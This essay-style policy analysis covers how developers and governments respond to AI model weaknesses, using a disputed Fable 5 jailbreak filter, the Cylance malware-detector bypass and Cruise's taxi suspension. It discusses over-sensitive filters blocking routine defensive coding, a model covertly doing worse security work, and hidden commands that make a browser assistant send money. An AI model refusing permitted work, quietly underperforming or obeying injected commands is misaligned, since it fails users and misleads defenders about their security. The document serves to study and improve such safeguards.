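By Anthropic's account, the new filter on Fable 5 may not pass that test. The filter sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which the company says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the filter does little to stop anyone who wants to find those flaws. It could still be useful if the technique works better on harder targets with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8, but then the government had more reason to worry than Anthropic admitted. The filter also helped make the model available again, which was valuable to customers but isn't evidence that the filter prevents attacks.

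The filter now interrupts routine coding and debugging more often, and Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that these tasks are the daily work of defence. She also thinks other American developers, trying to avoid similar orders, will make their filters too sensitive. She doesn't say how many defenders are affected, and Anthropic published no figure for the extra refusals, so outsiders can't weigh the disruption against the benefit.

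### Cutting powers and limiting users

A developer can often disable one of a model's functions faster than it can repair the model. If testers find a hidden command that makes a browser assistant send money, the developer can switch off payments within minutes and leave the rest of the assistant running. Customers who use the assistant to pay invoices then have to pay them by hand until the model is repaired.

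The developer should tell users which capabilities it has restricted. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the day after the model's launch, that Anthropic had retreated from hidden limits after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits are especially risky in security work. If a hospital's security team asks a model to check its software and the model quietly does a worse job, the team may believe the software is safe. If the model visibly refuses, the team at least knows to use another tool.

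Restricting who can use a model makes sense when defenders need an ability that filters can't keep from attackers. The government did this on 26 June in a letter that, Tech Policy Press reports, named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and covered their foreign employees. This approach disadvantages people who can't get on such a list. Moussouris expects that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, and a small clinic with no security staff is unlikely to make a list that officials draw up in a hurry.

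A developer also needs a way to restrict access for only some users, and it needs to be ready before an emergency. The June order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. Checking every user's nationality in advance would reduce their privacy, and it seems a poor way to find attackers. But a developer could prepare narrower controls, such as one that blocks new accounts while keeping the model running for hospitals and other approved customers.

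### What withdrawal costs

Withdrawal is the right response when attackers can do grave harm with the model and no narrower measure will stop them in time. It works only if the developer runs the model on its own servers, since nobody can recall open weights. Let $h$ be the harm that the weakness adds each day, $b$ the model's daily benefit, $T$ the number of days the repair takes and $S$ the one-off cost to customers of losing the model suddenly. If the choice is between leaving the model on and switching it off until the repair is ready, withdrawal is better when

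$$T \times (h - b) > S$$

Suppose the weakness adds $5 million of harm a day, the model brings $3 million of benefit a day, and the repair takes ten days. Withdrawing the model during the repair saves $20 million minus $S$. A few days after launch, $S$ might be $1 million. Two years later, when banks and hospitals have built the model into their daily work, $S$ might be $50 million, and withdrawal would do more harm than good.

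Forrester's *Total Recall* judges that Fable 5 was suspended too soon after release to hurt most businesses much, because few had built the model into their products, and warns that the next suspension may come later after release. But the suspension did affect individual users. A researcher quoted in Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* said the model had sped up her work considerably in the day and a half she had used it. She accepted the need for caution but objected to losing the model without warning or a date for its return.

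In June, the two sides disagreed mostly about $h$. Anthropic put it close to zero. If that was right, customers lost more than two weeks of use for nothing. The government evidently thought $h$ could be very large, but it published no estimate. Given this uncertainty, a pause of two or three days to reproduce Amazon's results would have been easier to defend than an order with no end date.

Customers can reduce $S$ by keeping a second supplier and practising the switch to it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) suggests that the risk of government action is another reason to do this. Hospitals and other safety-critical deployers should have to show, before they adopt a model, that they can work without it for a week. Without such a rule, its customers' dependence could protect a developer, because the more a sudden withdrawal would hurt customers, the easier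 it is to argue for leaving a dangerous model on.

### A malware detector and a taxi fleet

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced what they called a universal way to fool a malware detector made by Cylance, which used machine learning to decide whether a program was harmful. They made the same alteration to 384 malicious programs, and the detector classified nearly 90% of them as safe. Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, disputed that the technique was universal and said it defeated only one component of its product. Within days it had repaired the version that ran on its own servers and begun sending an update to customers' computers. It said that, besides blocking this alteration, it had removed the features of the model that were easiest to manipulate.

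The Cylance bypass was in one way worse than the one Amazon found, because it defeated the purpose people had bought the product for. But withdrawing the detector would have been a mistake. It still caught unaltered malware, and a customer who switched it off without a replacement would have been exposed to all of it. Repair was the better choice, as long as Cylance told customers not to rely on the detector alone until the update arrived.

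Cruise's driverless taxis show when withdrawal is justified. On 2 October 2023, one of them struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, although nobody had attacked its software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, stating that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

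A law firm that Cruise hired later found that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They tried to show the whole video, but connection problems may have interrupted it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators, and that December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service.

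Cruise issued a software update to its whole fleet that November to repair the fault, but regaining the regulators' trust was harder. An agency that learns about the worst part of a crash from somebody else has to assume that the company may be hiding other crashes, so it can't safely let the cars back on the road on the company's word. Pedestrians' safety depended on the agency having the facts. Passengers lost a service, and people the cars might have kept from injury lost that protection, but Cruise's own conduct largely caused these losses.

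In June 2026, the government withheld facts. Anthropic couldn't repair a danger that officials wouldn't describe, and customers couldn't judge whether to find another supplier. Secrecy about the attack itself can be necessary, but a department could still show the evidence to the developer and one independent laboratory under a duty of confidence.

### How a known fault comes to seem acceptable

Most weaknesses never lead to a public crisis. The developer knows about them, nothing bad happens, and after a while people stop worrying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had found on earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design allowed no such damage. Each shuttle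 came home safely, so they gradually accepted more damage, and each step looked reasonable compared with the one before. Vaughan stresses that they were mostly following their organisation's procedures.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher known for finding prompt injections, argued in 2025 that companies let AI agents act on a model's output with less and less supervision because it usually works, even though they know that the output is unreliable and that strangers can influence it. In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

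Suppose the board responsible for a browser assistant decides before launch to switch off payments if more than one hidden command in 1,000 succeeds. Six months later, the rate is two in 1,000 and nobody has reported a theft, so the board raises the limit to three. After another six months without a reported theft, it raises the limit to five. The board now accepts five times its original limit, though it has learned only that thieves have shown little interest in the assistant so far. If attackers begin to find it profitable, up to 500 of every 100,000 attempts could succeed, compared with 100 under the original limit.

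A board may have good reason to relax a limit if it has capped payments at $50, or shown that the successful commands can only change the colour of a page, because it then knows more about the harm a fooled model can do. A year without incidents gives it much less evidence about that harm. Before relaxing a limit, the board could ask whether it would have accepted the same test result before launch. If not, somebody should have to write down what has changed.

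The same drift could happen with jailbreaks that developers rate as minor. Anthropic was probably right that Amazon's finding was minor, but if a company receives fifty minor reports and none leads to an attack, its staff may read the fifty-first less carefully. False alarms from the government make this more likely.

### Triggers to fix before release

A trigger specifies a finding that obliges the developer to act, the action it must take, and a deadline. The developer should put triggers in writing before release, when it doesn't yet have customers to disappoint or a reputation to defend. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. That is a start, but its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and it sets no deadline for confirming severity.

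For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the triggers might look like this:

| Finding | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak gives no more help than other tools | Block it in a routine update | 30 days |
| Several variants of one technique give dangerous help | Widen the filter for that subject, and publish how many harmless requests it blocks | 48 hours |
| A hidden command makes the model send money or private data in repeated tests | Switch off that power for all users and tell them why | 4 hours |
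| A technique gives novices expert help with serious attacks, and the filters can't stop it | Admit only vetted users | 24 hours |
| A fooled model could kill people, and no narrower measure will prevent it | Withdraw the model | At once |

The times are illustrative, and a car developer would need shorter ones. The severity scales that followed the Fable 5 dispute could help sort jailbreaks into the rows. Every row can apply before anyone is harmed, but a confirmed injury or theft should move the response down at least one row.

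The deadlines should run from the first credible report. If the developer can't reproduce the attack by the deadline, or disputes how serious it is, it should take the action anyway while an outside laboratory decides, and undo it if the report proves wrong. For the last row, a mistaken report could lead the developer to switch off a useful model, so the laboratory should have to answer within 72 hours. Anthropic and the government had nobody to settle their dispute in this way.

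The head of testing should be able to repair, restrict or withdraw a model without asking the people responsible for sales. Restrictions should expire after, say, 60 days unless new tests justify keeping them, because a developer gets little blame for a filter that blocks too much, while defenders lose time to it every day. A withdrawn model should return only after someone outside the company has attacked the repaired version and the developer has given regulators the full record of what went wrong.

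Governments also need to set out in advance what would lead them to restrict a model. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary scheme for sharing them before release. That threat may make developers more cooperative, but they still don't know which finding would lead to another order. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law, and Senator Mark Warner, who criticised the June order, has asked Congress for clear rules on testing and approving advanced models. Such a law could require officials to show the developer their evidence within a day of an emergency order, and to cancel the order after two weeks unless an independent reviewer agrees to extend it.
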